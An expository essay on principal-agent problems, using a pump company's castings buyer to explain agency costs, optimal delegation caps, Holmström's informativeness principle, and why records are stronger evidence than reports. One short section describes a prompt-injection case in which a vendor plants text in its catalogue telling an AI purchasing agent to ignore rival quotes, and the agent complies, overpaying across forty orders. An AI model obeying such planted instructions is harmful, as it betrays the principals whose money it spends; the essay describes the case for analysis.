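# Principal-agent problems in delegated decisions and how records reduce them

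## What the principal-agent problem is

The principal-agent problem arises when one party decides or acts on behalf of another, knows more about the matter than the party it serves, and may want something different. Economists developed a theory of it in the 1970s, mainly for companies whose managers do not own them. Adam Smith had already written in 1776 that nobody could expect the directors of joint-stock companies, who manage other people's money, to watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. The problem also arises in government offices, universities and trade unions, and between house sellers and their estate agents.

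A company that makes pumps might employ a buyer to choose its suppliers. He spends about a million euros a year on metal castings, and he knows far better than anyone else in the company which foundries deliver late, which have idle furnaces and which would drop the price if asked. The sales manager of one foundry buys him lunches, wine in December and football tickets, and over the years the buyer places more and more of the orders there.

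The company is the principal, the party that bears the results of a decision made on its behalf. The buyer is the agent, the party who decides or acts for the principal. The company sees the castings and the invoices, but not whether the buyer asked three foundries for a quote or only the one he likes. Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard. The principal sees some of the results of what the agent does, but not the actions themselves. A signal is anything observed that bears on what the agent did or knew. A high price is a weak signal, because steel may have become more expensive. The buyer also has hidden information, meaning facts that matter for the choice and that the company lacks, such as that a rival foundry has spare capacity and would sell for less. Hidden information can also be about the agent himself, since an applicant for the buyer's job usually has a better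 idea than the company of how good he is at the work.

Even when the company finds something out, it may be unable to use it. Suppose the purchasing director runs into the buyer at a match, in the foundry's box. Both now know about the tickets. If the buyer later denies it before a labour court and the director has only her word, the fact is not verifiable, meaning she cannot prove it to a third party such as an auditor or a court.

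### Agency costs

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) is the most cited account of the costs of delegation. It defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people engage another to perform a service for them and give that person some power to decide.

Jensen and Meckling start with a manager who owns his whole firm. He spends some of its money on things he enjoys, such as having a handsome office or buying supplies from friends, and each dollar he spends costs him a dollar. Once he has sold 5 percent of the shares, each dollar costs him only 95 cents, so he spends a little more. The pump company's buyer owns no shares, so an overpriced casting costs him nothing directly. Jensen and Meckling thought the main loss was more likely to come from the manager putting less effort into finding new ventures as his stake shrinks, because that work is tiring, than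 from such perks. Similarly, the buyer might stop looking for new foundries.

They then divided agency cost into three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on assurances (they called this bonding), and the residual loss, which is the harm to the principal from decisions that still differ from what it would have wanted. Some invented figures show how these parts trade off. Suppose the castings would cost €1,000,000 a year if the buyer always chose what the company would choose if it knew what he knows. Without any checks, he spends €1,080,000. The company could have a colleague collect rival quotes on the largest orders. The buyer could keep a register of gifts and pay for insurance that compensates the company if he defrauds it.

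| Euros per year | No checks | Quotes on large orders | Quotes on every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, paid by the company | 0 | 15,000 | 40,000 |
| Bonding, paid by the buyer | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Residual loss | 80,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Agency cost | 80,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 |

Checking the large orders saves more than it costs. Checking every order would cost another €25,000 and save only another €15,000, so a sensible company stops before it has eliminated the overpayment. Jensen and Meckling argued that calling the remaining loss wasteful is like calling a world inefficient because iron ore is scarce in it. In practice, a real company could not fill in the table. It knows what it spends on checks, but to calculate the residual loss it would need to know what a perfectly loyal buyer would have paid, and nobody observes that buyer.

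An agent can gain by paying for assurances about his own conduct. Jensen and Meckling explain this with the case of an owner who sells part of his firm and keeps a fraction α. Let V* be the firm's value when he owns all of it and V′ its lower value once he owns only α and spends more freely. Investors who foresee this pay (1 − α)V′ for their part. His wealth is then (1 − α)V′ + αV′ = V′, so he bears the whole drop from V* to V′. He therefore gains by offering to let an outside accountant audit the books, as long as the audit costs less than the value it restores. The argument depends on investors guessing his behaviour correctly on average. An employer hiring a buyer can hardly price future favouritism that accurately, so the effect is probably weaker there, but an applicant who can offer conduct that others can check still offers the employer something of value.

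The principal also tends to lose more when the agent is harder to replace. A buyer who is the only person at the company who knows the foundries can accept more lunches from them without being fired than a buyer who is easy to replace.

### Error, incompetence and open conflict

If the company finds that it paid 8 percent too much for castings, it cannot tell from the invoice whether the buyer was disloyal, because other causes would produce the same invoice. He may have made an honest error, signing a six-month contract in March for good reasons before prices fell in April. The company would have made the same choice had it known what he knew. He may be doing his best but never have learned to read a foundry's cost breakdown. Or his sister may own the foundry, as he told the company on the day he joined. His interests then conflict with the company's, but the company knows this and can give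 the castings to someone else to buy.

These cases help to test a claim by LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, that in economic settings competing incentives are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a principal-agent problem. LaCroix argues that they are not sufficient because, in the idealised model, a principal who has the same information as the agent can write a contract that makes the agent serve her even though their goals differ. He adds that they are not necessary because an agent with the same incentives as the principal may still inadvertently do what she does not want if one of them lacks information.

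The buyer with the sister fits the first half. If the company leaves him in charge of castings but sees every quote he sees, and tells him to take the best offer or lose his job, he does not favour his sister, though he would like to, and the company loses nothing. So a divergence of interests is not enough by itself to create the problem. But this result requires someone to read and understand the quotes, and a court must be able to see what the company saw if the buyer contests his dismissal. LaCroix counts non-verifiability among the asymmetries of information, although the two parties may know the same things and only the outsider lacks the information. "The same information" must therefore extend to the court, and getting it there costs money. Outside the idealised model, a conflict of interest will nearly always leave the principal worse off, if only by the cost of checking.

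A delegated decision can also cause a loss when the agent wants exactly what the principal wants. Suppose a company's buyer shares its aims, but the engineers don't tell him that next year's pump will run hotter, and he buys a cheaper casting that cracks. The principal knew more than the agent here. If the buyer had been the one who knew more, he would have used that knowledge for the company, and the asymmetry would have done no harm. With shared aims, a loss arises only where the agent lacks some knowledge or skill. Whether that counts as a principal-agent problem depends partly on the definition. The usual definition requires a difference in what the parties want, so the cracked casting is a failure of communication, and a bonus for the buyer would not have prevented it.

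Hendry (2002), in *The principal's other problems*, preferred the wider definition. He rebuilt agency theory on the assumption that agents are honest and dutiful, and found that, with one exception, it made essentially the same predictions as the standard version. He concluded that effects economists commonly attribute to self-seeking may come from the relationship itself.

*Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, 2009) provides some evidence on how much each cause matters among real buyers. The study used a policy experiment with a national procurement agency to examine what Italian public bodies paid for standardised goods. It separated active waste, which benefits the official who decides (bribery, for example), from passive waste, which does not (inefficiency due to red tape, for example). Some bodies paid systematically more than others for equivalent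 goods, and passive waste made up 83 percent of the estimated waste. According to FREE Policy Briefs, the study estimated that public buyers would save 21 percent of their spending if they all paid what those at the cheapest tenth percentile paid.

That is a strong reason not to assume bad faith when a price is high. It does not show that the rest was due to lack of skill, since red tape also counts as passive. The researchers could compare prices only because the goods were standardised. Castings made to a customer's own drawing are much harder to compare, which probably leaves more room for favouritism. The pump company still has to find out which kind of buyer it has before choosing between a warning, a training course and leaving him alone.

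### Remedies

Principals have five standard remedies.

- Pay tied to results gives the buyer a share of what he saves against a benchmark price, so that a dear casting costs him something too.
- Limits on authority cap what he may order alone; Fama and Jensen (1983) argued that organisations as different as financial mutuals and nonprofits control agency problems by separating those who propose and carry out decisions from those who approve and monitor them.
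- Monitoring, in the ordinary sense of watching and checking (Jensen and Meckling's term also covers pay schemes, budgets and rules), makes it likelier that the company notices favouritism.
- Reputation makes today's conduct matter for his next job.
- Choice of agent means hiring someone able and honest in the first place.

The law backs all five. *Agency Revisited* (Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber, 2007) showed in a model that a legal remedy for breach of duty can produce the same outcome as full information, solving the problems of both hidden action and hidden information. A court can apply such a remedy only if someone can prove the breach.

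Records help with all of these remedies. The buyer's bonus requires a history of prices. A spending limit is of little use unless the order book shows whether he split one large order into two small ones. A future employer who wants more than a friendly reference needs some trace of how he behaved in his last job. A record is a lasting trace of a decision, its inputs or its execution that someone can examine later, such as the quotes on file, the signed order or the emails to the foundry. A report, by contrast, is the agent's own account of what he did or found. In an audit, someone other than the agent checks records against each other or against the facts.

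### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as browsers, code or payment systems. In 2026, companies trust such agents to write software, handle customers' requests and place orders. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) describe a case similar to that of the pump company's buyer. A manufacturer's AI agent is allowed to reorder supplies for up to 50,000 rupees at a time, and a vendor plants text in its catalogue page telling any reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20 percent above the market price before the monthly review. The principals of such a system may include the developer, who trains the AI model, the deployer, who offers it in a service, and the user, who gives it tasks. On LaCroix's account, they may also include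 people whom the system merely affects. Researchers disagree about how far a theory about people with their own interests applies to software like this agent, which gained nothing from the vendor's trick.

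## What delegation loses and what information recovers

A real company can't measure its residual loss. In a simple enough model, though, we can work out what a perfectly loyal buyer would do, and use that to calculate how much the company loses by delegating and how much it recovers with each kind of record.

### Hidden information: how many tonnes to order

Suppose a company has to decide how many tonnes of castings to buy now in case prices rise in the spring. The right amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 tonnes. The company's buyer learns the right amount by phoning the foundries, but the company doesn't know it. He also likes to please his friends at one foundry, so he would always rather order 20 tonnes more than the company needs. The harm to the company is proportional to the square of the error, so ordering 20 tonnes too many does four times as much harm as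 ordering 10 too many.

Let θ be the right order, d the actual order and b = 0.2 the buyer's bias, all in units of 100 tonnes. The company loses (d − θ)² and the buyer loses (d − θ − b)². The company can't pay him more for a better order and can only choose which orders to allow.

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) traces the theory to Bengt Holmström's doctoral thesis. Holmström returned to the subject in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1980). *Delegation without Priors* (2026) calls the version with squared losses and an upward bias canonical, and credits it to Holmström and to Melumad and Shibano's *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (1991).

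If the company decides without the buyer, its best guess is 50 tonnes. The average squared error is then 1/12, or 0.083, the same as if the guess were off by 29 tonnes every time.

The company could also ask the buyer for the figure and then place the order itself. If he expects the company to believe him, he will add 20 tonnes. The company will therefore discount what he tells it, and he will exaggerate further. In Crawford and Sobel's (1982) model, the buyer can convey only rough information. With these numbers, he can credibly tell the company at most whether the right order is below or above 10 tonnes, and the company then orders 5 or 55. When the right order is exactly 10, he would like 30, which is equally far from 5 and 55, so he has no reason to lie. The company's loss is 0.061. A neutral mediator may help a little. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) found that mediation improves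 on direct talks unless the conflict of interest is low.

If the company leaves the order to the buyer, he always buys 20 tonnes too many and the company loses 0.2² = 0.04. So with this bias, the company does better to let him decide than to ask him and then decide itself. Free delegation beats a blind guess for any bias below about 29 tonnes.

Letting him order any amount up to 80 tonnes is better still. When the right order is below 60 tonnes, he still buys 20 too many. When it is higher than that, he buys exactly 80, which is less than 20 too many at first and then, once the right order passes 80, too few. The company's loss is

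0.6 × 0.2² + ∫ (0.8 − θ)² dθ, with θ running from 0.6 to 1, which is 0.024 + 0.005 = 0.029.

The best cap is 80 tonnes because that is the average right order in the cases where the cap binds, between 60 and 100. For any bias b up to one half, the best cap is 1 − b and the company loses b² − (4/3)b³. At a bias of one half, the cap is 50 tonnes and the company might as well decide for itself. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found more generally that a principal should let the agent choose freely within limits when the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's.

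The company can enforce the cap with only a record of what the buyer ordered, without learning what the right order was. But not knowing the right order hurts the company whenever that order is, say, 95 tonnes, because the cap limits the buyer to 80 when both would like to buy more. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) also points out this drawback of caps.

Now suppose the company can later prove what the right order was, using the dated quotes and emails the buyer had at the time. It tells him to order the right amount or lose his job. If he values the job more than the favour to his friends, he orders θ every time and the company loses nothing. This goes beyond the delegation model, because the company now has a penalty. The company also has to reconstruct what the buyer could have known when he ordered. The price in June is poor evidence of that, and judging him by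 it would punish honest errors.

Even a much cruder record helps, such as one that shows only whether the right order was above or below 50 tonnes. The company can then cap the buyer's orders at 80 tonnes if it was above and 30 if it was below, which reduces the company's loss to 0.019. The buyer knows beforehand which cap will apply because he knows the right order.

| Arrangement | What the company must be able to prove | Company's loss | Buyer's loss |
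|---|---|---|---|
| Company orders 50 tonnes | nothing | 0.083 | 0.123 |
| Company asks, then orders | nothing | 0.061 | 0.101 |
| Buyer orders freely | nothing | 0.040 | 0 |
| Buyer orders up to 80 tonnes | his order | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| Cap of 30 or 80 tonnes, depending on the facts | his order, and whether the right one was above 50 | 0.019 | 0.043 |
| Buyer must order the right amount | his order and the right one | 0 | 0.040 |

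The buyer's losses help explain who will want records. A buyer who already orders freely would be worse off with any of them. A buyer whose company doesn't trust him with orders at all would gain by offering to keep a complete file of quotes, because his loss would fall from 0.123 to 0.040. He would be like the owner in Jensen and Meckling's account who offers to let an accountant audit his books. But the buyer and the company won't always agree on such changes. Melumad and Shibano showed that when the two sides disagree enough, introducing communication helps the decision maker and hurts the informed party.

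So far the buyer has learned the right order without effort. If he has to spend an afternoon on the telephone to learn it, a plain cap gives him little reason to bother, since he can order 70 tonnes (the average right order plus his 20) and be roughly content. Ball and Gao (2024) found that the principal may then want to forbid some intermediate decisions as well as the highest ones, to make staying ignorant less comfortable for the agent. For instance, the pump company could rule out orders around 70 tonnes, so that a buyer who had called nobody would have to risk a clearly smaller or larger one.

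The company can also gain by looking at several decisions together. Suppose the buyer orders two kinds of casting and wants too much of both. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* finds that when the bias is strong, the principal should fix the sum of the two decisions and leave the difference to the agent. The buyer's two biases then cancel out, because he can raise one order only by lowering the other and doesn't want to favour either. If the two right figures are independent and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 tonnes, fixing the total at 100 halves the company's combined loss from 2/12 to 1/12, however biased he is. To do this, the company needs an order book that covers both castings, but it still doesn't need to know the right orders.

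All these rules depend on the company knowing roughly how biased the buyer is and which orders are likely to be right. *Delegation without Priors* drops the second assumption and has the principal minimise the largest regret it could suffer in any state of the world. The best rule then allows a default decision and a range of higher decisions, with a gap between them and the exact limits drawn at random. Under such a rule the buyer would place a standard order unless he wanted a much larger one, in which case he would have some freedom over its size. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) extends Holmström's question to agents who may have better options than accepting the arrangement. According to *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, other researchers let the principal make some decisions burdensome without forbidding them. Companies do something similar when they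 demand a long written justification for a large order.

### Hidden action: paying for effort

So far the pump company could see the order but not the reasons for it. With hidden action, the company can't see how much work the buyer put into finding a supplier, and may have only the price he got to judge him by.

Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, studied how to pay an agent in that position. The agent chooses an action a, which one can think of as effort. Effort and luck together produce a result x in money. The agent receives a share s(x), which can depend only on the result, and the principal keeps x − s(x). Let G be the principal's utility from money, U the agent's utility from money, and V(a) what the effort costs him. The principal's problem is to choose s and a so as to

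maximise E[G(x − s(x))],

subject to E[U(s(x))] − V(a) ≥ H,

and subject to a being the action that maximises E[U(s(x))] − V(a) for the agent.

E stands for the average over luck. The condition with H ensures that the agent does at least as well as he could elsewhere, so he takes the job. The last condition is needed because the principal can't see a, so she has to expect the agent to do whatever suits him best under the pay scheme. If she could see a, she would drop that condition, pay him for the effort she wanted and punish him for anything else.

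If the principal could observe the agent's effort, pay would only have to divide risk sensibly. A principal who doesn't mind risk would pay a fixed wage to an agent who does. But when effort is hidden, a fixed wage gives the agent no reason to work hard. Some of his pay therefore has to depend on the result, which is partly luck, and the principal has to compensate him for that risk. Hidden action costs her this extra pay even when the agent works hard.

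Holmström's formula for the best pay scheme is

G′(x − s(x)) / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, a) / f(x, a).

G′ and U′ are the values of one more euro to the principal and to the agent. The number λ reflects how much the agent must get to take the job, and μ reflects how hard it is to motivate him. If μ were zero, the formula would describe the best division of risk. Holmström proved that, under fairly mild conditions, μ is greater than zero whenever effort is hidden. The density f(x, a) measures how likely a result x is when the agent chooses a, and fₐ measures how much that changes when he works slightly harder. The ratio fₐ/f is positive for results that harder work makes more likely and negative for results it makes less likely. The agent should earn more than under pure risk sharing when the ratio is positive and less when it is negative.

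Under this formula, pay depends on how strongly the output indicates effort, so a more valuable output may not earn more pay. *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (Stole, 1993) gives an example with low, middling and high outputs. Their probabilities are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 with high effort, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 with low effort. The middling output is four times as likely with low effort as with high effort, while the low output is only 1.25 times as likely. The principal should therefore pay least for the middling output, although it is worth more to her than the low output.

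In the model, the principal designs the pay scheme to make the agent work a certain amount, so she already knows how hard he will work and learns nothing more about his effort from the result. The result still matters because she promised to pay according to it. Stole adds that once the agent has done the work, both of them would usually gain from replacing the scheme with a safer wage. If the agent expects that, he has no reason to work. A record used to set pay therefore improves his conduct only if he believes the principal will act on it.

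### When a signal has value

Suppose the principal can base pay on both the result and a signal, such as a supervisor's note or a telephone log. Holmström defined a signal as valuable if it allows a contract that makes both the principal and the agent better off. He showed, as Steven Shavell also did in 1979, that a signal is valuable if and only if it provides information about the agent's action beyond what the result already reveals.

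The exact condition uses the idea of a sufficient statistic. Suppose someone tosses a coin a hundred times and you want to know whether it is fair. Once you know that it came up heads 63 times, it doesn't help to learn in which order the heads came. The number of heads is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains everything in the data that bears on the question. In the same way, the result x is sufficient when someone who knows x learns nothing more about the agent's effort from y. In symbols, that is the case when

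f(x, y, a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a),

so that effort affects only the part of the formula that leaves out y. The signal is worthless if this equation holds and valuable if it doesn't.

In burglary insurance, the size of the loss can be a worthless signal. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) supposes that good locks make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much a burglar takes once inside. A break-in is then evidence about the locks, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence. The insurer should therefore charge the householder a fixed deductible and pay the rest, however large.

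In the model, the theorem shows that the company can gain from even a very unreliable signal, although using it makes the agent's pay depend on another source of luck. Suppose a supervisor checks on a buyer at random moments and sometimes mistakes him for idle when he is busy. The company can add a euro to his pay after a good report and deduct an amount that makes the change neutral on average. For small stakes, the harm from risk grows with the square of the stake, while the incentive grows in proportion to it. Cutting the stake to a tenth leaves a tenth of the incentive and a hundredth of the harm, so the company always gains if the stake is small enough.

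A record of circumstances may be as useful as a record of the agent's conduct. If the pump company knows what steel cost last month, it can tell whether a high casting price came from expensive steel or from the agent's idleness or lunches with suppliers. Holmström explains that this is why it can make sense to compare an agent with others who face the same market, even though he has no control over them. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, proved that if both sides can observe the result and all the luck that went into it, the principal gains nothing by also observing the action, because she can work it out from the other two.

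In each of these cases, both sides observe the signal and it is verifiable, unlike a supervisor's private impression. Holmström thought firms can still use such impressions, because a firm that treated its staff unfairly would get a bad reputation among the people it wants to hire.

### The repairman

Holmström illustrated his theorem with a machine repairman. The harder the repairman works, the longer the machine runs before a part fails. The owner is risk-neutral and earns money for as long as the machine runs. The repairman is risk-averse. His utility from a wage w is 2√w, and effort a reduces his utility by a².

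In the simplest version, the machine stops only when one of the repairman's own parts fails, and the average running time equals his effort. When λ is 1/2, his effort under the best contract is 1/2. An owner who could see his effort would ask for 1, so hidden action halves it.

Holmström then adds a part that the repairman cannot control and that lasts k on average. The machine stops as soon as either kind of part fails. The owner always knows how long it ran, but she needs a record to know whether the part that failed was the repairman's. The numbers that follow are calculated from Holmström's formulas with a, k and λ all equal to 1/2. Time is in years and pay in thousands of euros, so the average life is six months for each kind of part and three months for the machine.

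Since the owner doesn't mind risk, the pay formula becomes √s = λ + μ · fₐ/f. Without the record, the ratio fₐ/f is 4x − 1. It is zero when the machine runs for exactly the average three months, and it rises by 1 for every extra quarter of a year. The number μ is a³(1 + a/k)², or 1/2. So √s = 1/2 + (4x − 1)/2 = 2x, and the repairman gets

s = 4x².

With the record, there are two cases. If his own part failed, the ratio is 4x − 2, which turns positive only after six months. If the other part failed, it is 4x, which is never negative, because his parts were still working when the machine stopped. The number μ falls to a³(1 + a/k), or 1/4. He then gets

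s = x² if his own part failed, and s = (1/2 + x)² if the other part did.

| Machine runs for | No record | Record: his part failed | Record: other part failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time at all | €0 | €0 | €250 |
| 3 months | €250 | €63 | €563 |
| 6 months | €1,000 | €250 | €1,000 |
| 12 months | €4,000 | €1,000 | €2,250 |
| Average pay | €500 | €125 | €625 |

The two kinds of failure are equally likely, so his average pay is €375 (3/8) with the record and €500 (1/2) without it. He works equally hard under both contracts and is equally well off, with a utility of 3/4. The owner saves €125 per job because she has to compensate him for less exposure to luck. If she could see his effort directly, she would pay him a fixed €250. Hidden effort costs her €250 per job without the record and €125 with it, so the record recovers half of her loss.

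The owner keeps the whole saving in this calculation, but she could give the repairman part of it and they would both gain. He also gains some protection. If the other part fails on the first day, he gets €250 with the record and nothing without it. (The machine does have to earn the owner more than his pay, or she wouldn't run it. With the running time worth exactly one unit a year, as in Holmström's paper, these numbers would lose her money. A higher value would not change the cost of getting a given effort out of him.)

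### Limits of the theorem

Holmström pointed out that his theorem leaves open how much a signal is worth. In the repairman's case, if the owner wants the same effort with and without the record, the record saves her a⁴ · (a/k) · (1 + a/k) per job. When the other part lasts six months on average, that is €125. When it lasts five years on average, it rarely causes the breakdown, and the saving drops to about €7. The record is informative in both cases, so by the theorem it is valuable in both. But if it costs €20 to take the machine apart and find the broken part, the owner should do so only when the other part lasts six months on average.

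The theorem assumes that the signal costs nothing to collect or use in the contract. This is rarely true, although checking at random or only after bad results lowers the cost. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (Li and Yang, 2018) models a principal who pays for the information she uses. Its motivating example is a call centre, where software turns recorded conversations into ratings such as "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory". The centre already has the recordings and must decide how finely to grade them. In the basic model, it should rank conversations by how strongly they indicate effort and divide the ranking at a few cut-off points.

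One of Li and Yang's examples shows how much finer grades are worth. The worker's utility is the square root of his wage, and the evidence of effort is spread evenly over a fixed range. If effort lowers the worker's utility by c, then by their formula the lowest average wage that makes him work is 27c² with two grades and 25c² with three. No scale, however fine, brings it below 24c². Two grades therefore bring the wage close to its minimum, and a company that pays for every extra grade would soon stop adding them. This fits Holmström's 1979 remark that a contract can gain from an informative signal merely by sorting it into two classes, which he thought might explain why such contracts are common. Harris and Raviv likewise found that under certain kinds of monitoring, the best contract pays the agent by an agreed schedule if his work looks acceptable and otherwise gives him a worse fixed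 payment, for instance by dismissing him.

Harris and Raviv also identified the two cases in which monitoring adds nothing. In the first, no uncertainty remains afterwards about how the action led to the result, so the principal can tell from the result what the agent did. In the second, the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about his average income. The owner can then rent the machine to the repairman for a fixed sum and let him keep everything it earns. Because the repairman gets the full benefit of his own care, he takes the right amount of it, and the owner doesn't need to know how hard he works. Stole calls this selling the enterprise to the agent.

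The pump company could in principle likewise pay its buyer a fixed sum for the year's castings and let him keep whatever he saved. If steel prices doubled, however, he would have to cover perhaps several hundred thousand euros himself, which few employees could afford. He might also buy castings that crack, unless the company could check their quality. Harris and Raviv showed that the principal can potentially gain from monitoring when neither of their exceptions applies.

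Even then, the gain can be tiny. Holmström cites an example by the economist James Mirrlees in which watching the agent directly is worth almost nothing. Very bad results are such strong evidence of idleness that the principal can threaten a terrible punishment for them and almost never have to carry it out. The example requires unlimited punishments, and Holmström later called it extremely unrealistic. Still, it shows that the value of a record depends on what else the principal can threaten or promise.

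Real contracts give the theory mixed support. In 1979 Holmström saw support for it in commercial contracts full of clauses about strikes, accidents and natural disasters. But in his 2016 lecture he observed that firms use performance pay rather sparingly and that most employees are on fixed pay. He also conceded that the basic model can't explain the shapes of common pay schemes, such as the universal use of piece rates. Part of the reason is that an agent with several tasks may neglect those the principal can't measure, so basing pay on a signal about one task can do harm. The model described here has only one task, so it can't show this. The theorem also assumes the principal can use any pay scheme she likes. If she limits herself to simple ones, such as a fixed percentage, an informative signal may not help her.

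The last extension in Holmström's paper combines the two kinds of hidden knowledge. The agent signs the contract and then, before acting, learns something about how hard the job will be. For example, a buyer might hear that a foundry has spare capacity. A signal that is uninformative about the action is still worthless, and an informative one is still valuable except in rare cases that any small change in the numbers would remove.

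The most serious qualification of the theorem is that it depends on which wrongdoing tempts the agent. Holmström's proof uses a shortcut called the first-order approach, which assumes that if the agent can't gain by working slightly more or slightly less, he also can't gain by doing something completely different. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019) argue in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* that this shortcut often fails. An academic who normally goes to the office may consider staying home for the day, which is a larger step than leaving a minute early. Many decisions, such as where to build a factory or whom to promote, can't naturally be ranked by effort.

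In their example, a manager can invest in a project his firm understands, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a hopeless project that interests him. A record of his office hours helps the firm detect shirking. But if the hopeless project tempts him more than shirking does, the record is useless, because he can sit at his desk all day and still invest in that project. The firm then needs a targeted audit of where the money went.

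Chaigneau and colleagues then asked whether a signal always has value if it helps to tell the right action from every other one. They found that it may not when the agent is equally tempted by two kinds of misconduct, because a change in pay that discourages one may encourage the other just as much. This requires an exact balance between the two, and they proved that the signal has value in all other cases.

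For the pump company, the office hours are the important part. A log of the buyer's telephone calls would help against a buyer who is too lazy to ask for quotes. But a buyer who wants his football tickets can call three foundries every week and still give the order to his friend. To catch him, the company needs the quotes themselves.

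## What a record is and why it can be stronger evidence than a report

A record lasts, whereas a colleague who sat beside the buyer while he telephoned would forget most of what she noticed by the time the castings started to crack. The purchasing director can read the record even though she wasn't there, compare it with other records, such as the foundries' own copies of their quotes, and show it to a labour court. The colleague would, however, notice things that no file contains, such as that the buyer calls the rival foundries at lunchtime, when nobody answers.

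The company has other information about the order that is easy to mistake for a record of the decision. The buyer's monthly summary, in which he writes that he asked three foundries and took the best offer, is a report. Filing the summary produces a record, but only of what he claimed. The average price per tonne measures only results. If he says he chose the more expensive foundry because it delivers faster, that is an explanation. Nobody can look up his real reasons, but the delivery notes may show that this foundry was late four times last year.

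### Four tests of a record

To judge how strong a record is, it helps to ask who wrote it and when, what it leaves out, and whether anyone can change it.

A record is weaker if its author could gain from a false entry. The buyer's own note of a telephone call is weaker evidence than a quote that a rival foundry emailed, because the rival wanted the order and had no wish to cover for him. A record made at the time is stronger than one written later, because people forget and because a writer who knows how a decision turned out can fit the account to it. A record with only true entries can still mislead by omission. A file with three genuine quotes looks complete after the buyer has deleted the fourth and cheapest. A spreadsheet on the buyer's own computer is weak evidence because he can edit it whenever he likes. A copy held by someone else would expose the edit, as would a tamper-evident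 computer log.

A written document can be a report rather than a record. Suppose the director asks in June about a large order from March, and the buyer writes her a two-page memo on why he placed it. A court can read the memo, but he wrote it three months after the order, knowing that prices had since fallen, and he chose what to include. It still has some use, because it commits him to one account that the director can compare with the quotes. The same memo sent on the day of the order would be much better evidence of his reasons, though not proof that he gave the real ones.

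The secretary writes up the minutes after a meeting, and the members approve them at the next one. Approval makes up for much of the delay when the members want different things, because anyone whose position the minutes misstate will object. It adds little when they all want to hide the same thing. For example, a purchasing committee whose members all accepted a supplier's hospitality can unanimously approve minutes that don't mention it. Minutes also tend to record the decision but not the discussion, so they are poor evidence of what the members knew.

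A machine prints a till receipt at the moment of sale, and the cashier can't alter the copy the customer takes away. But the till records only the sales the cashier enters. If she pockets the cash and enters nothing, there is no false record for anyone to find. Some cafés therefore promise a free meal to any customer who doesn't get a receipt, which gives customers a reason to notice a missing one.

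A supplier's invoice comes from outside the company. If it matches the buyer's order, the two documents are strong evidence of what the two sides agreed, because they have different authors. The match doesn't show that the price was fair, since the buyer and the supplier's sales manager can agree on an inflated price and both record it correctly. The invoice also adds much less evidence if the two are friends, as they may well be after years of gifts such as football tickets.

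### How one false entry requires others

In double-entry bookkeeping, the bookkeeper enters every transaction in two accounts, for equal amounts. When the pump company buys castings for €10,000 on credit, he adds €10,000 to the stock account and €10,000 to the account for what the company owes the foundry. When the company pays, he takes €10,000 off the debt and €10,000 off the bank balance.

Suppose the bookkeeper secretly transfers €10,000 from the company to himself. If he enters nothing, the books show €10,000 more in the bank than the bank's statement does. If he only lowers the bank balance, the books no longer balance. He therefore needs a second, false entry, and whichever one he picks, someone else could discover the theft.

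| What the second entry claims | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| The company bought castings for €10,000 | A count of the warehouse finds them missing |
| The company paid a debt to the foundry | The foundry still asks for its money |
| The company paid for a repair | Nobody can produce a genuine invoice from the repairer |

Double entry doesn't prevent fraud by itself, because books with two false entries of the same size still balance. But it forces the thief to make a false claim about something outside the books, such as a warehouse or another firm, and someone still has to check that claim.

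Before paying for a purchase, companies similarly compare the buyer's order, the warehouse clerk's note of what arrived and the foundry's invoice. If the foundry delivers 40 tonnes but bills for the 50 ordered, the fraud works only if the clerk also records 50. The next stock count will then be 10 tonnes short unless the person counting joins in. If one employee in ten would go along with such a fraud, and it needs two who decide independently, the chance that both agree is one in a hundred. The chance is much higher if they are friends or if one is the other's boss. *Recordkeeping and Human Evolution* (Basu and Waymire, 2006) describes how internal controls and auditors turn records of transactions into "hard" information, which, in the words of the accounting scholar Yuji Ijiri, makes it "difficult for people to disagree" later.

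All three documents can still show the same price when that price is 8 percent too high, and the buyer is the one who has the rival quotes that would show it is too high.

### Why silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published arguments that someone in the buyer's position would end up showing the director all his files, including the unfavorable ones, provided that the director knows the buyer has them and the buyer can't falsify them.

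Suppose the file on an order scores how well the buyer bought, from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The buyer wants the director to think the score is as high as possible. If she assumes an average score of 50 when she sees no file, he will show her any file that scores above 50. She realises this, so she takes a withheld file to mean a score between 0 and 50 and lowers her estimate to 25. He then benefits from also showing files that score between 25 and 50, which lowers the average score of the files he withholds to 12.5, and so on. The process stops only when he shows every file that scores above 0 and she assumes that a withheld file scores 0.

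Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number, because the customer can count the apples later and hold him to a guarantee, but he can be vague. If he says a box contains at least six apples, the customer concludes it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the customer concludes the box is empty.

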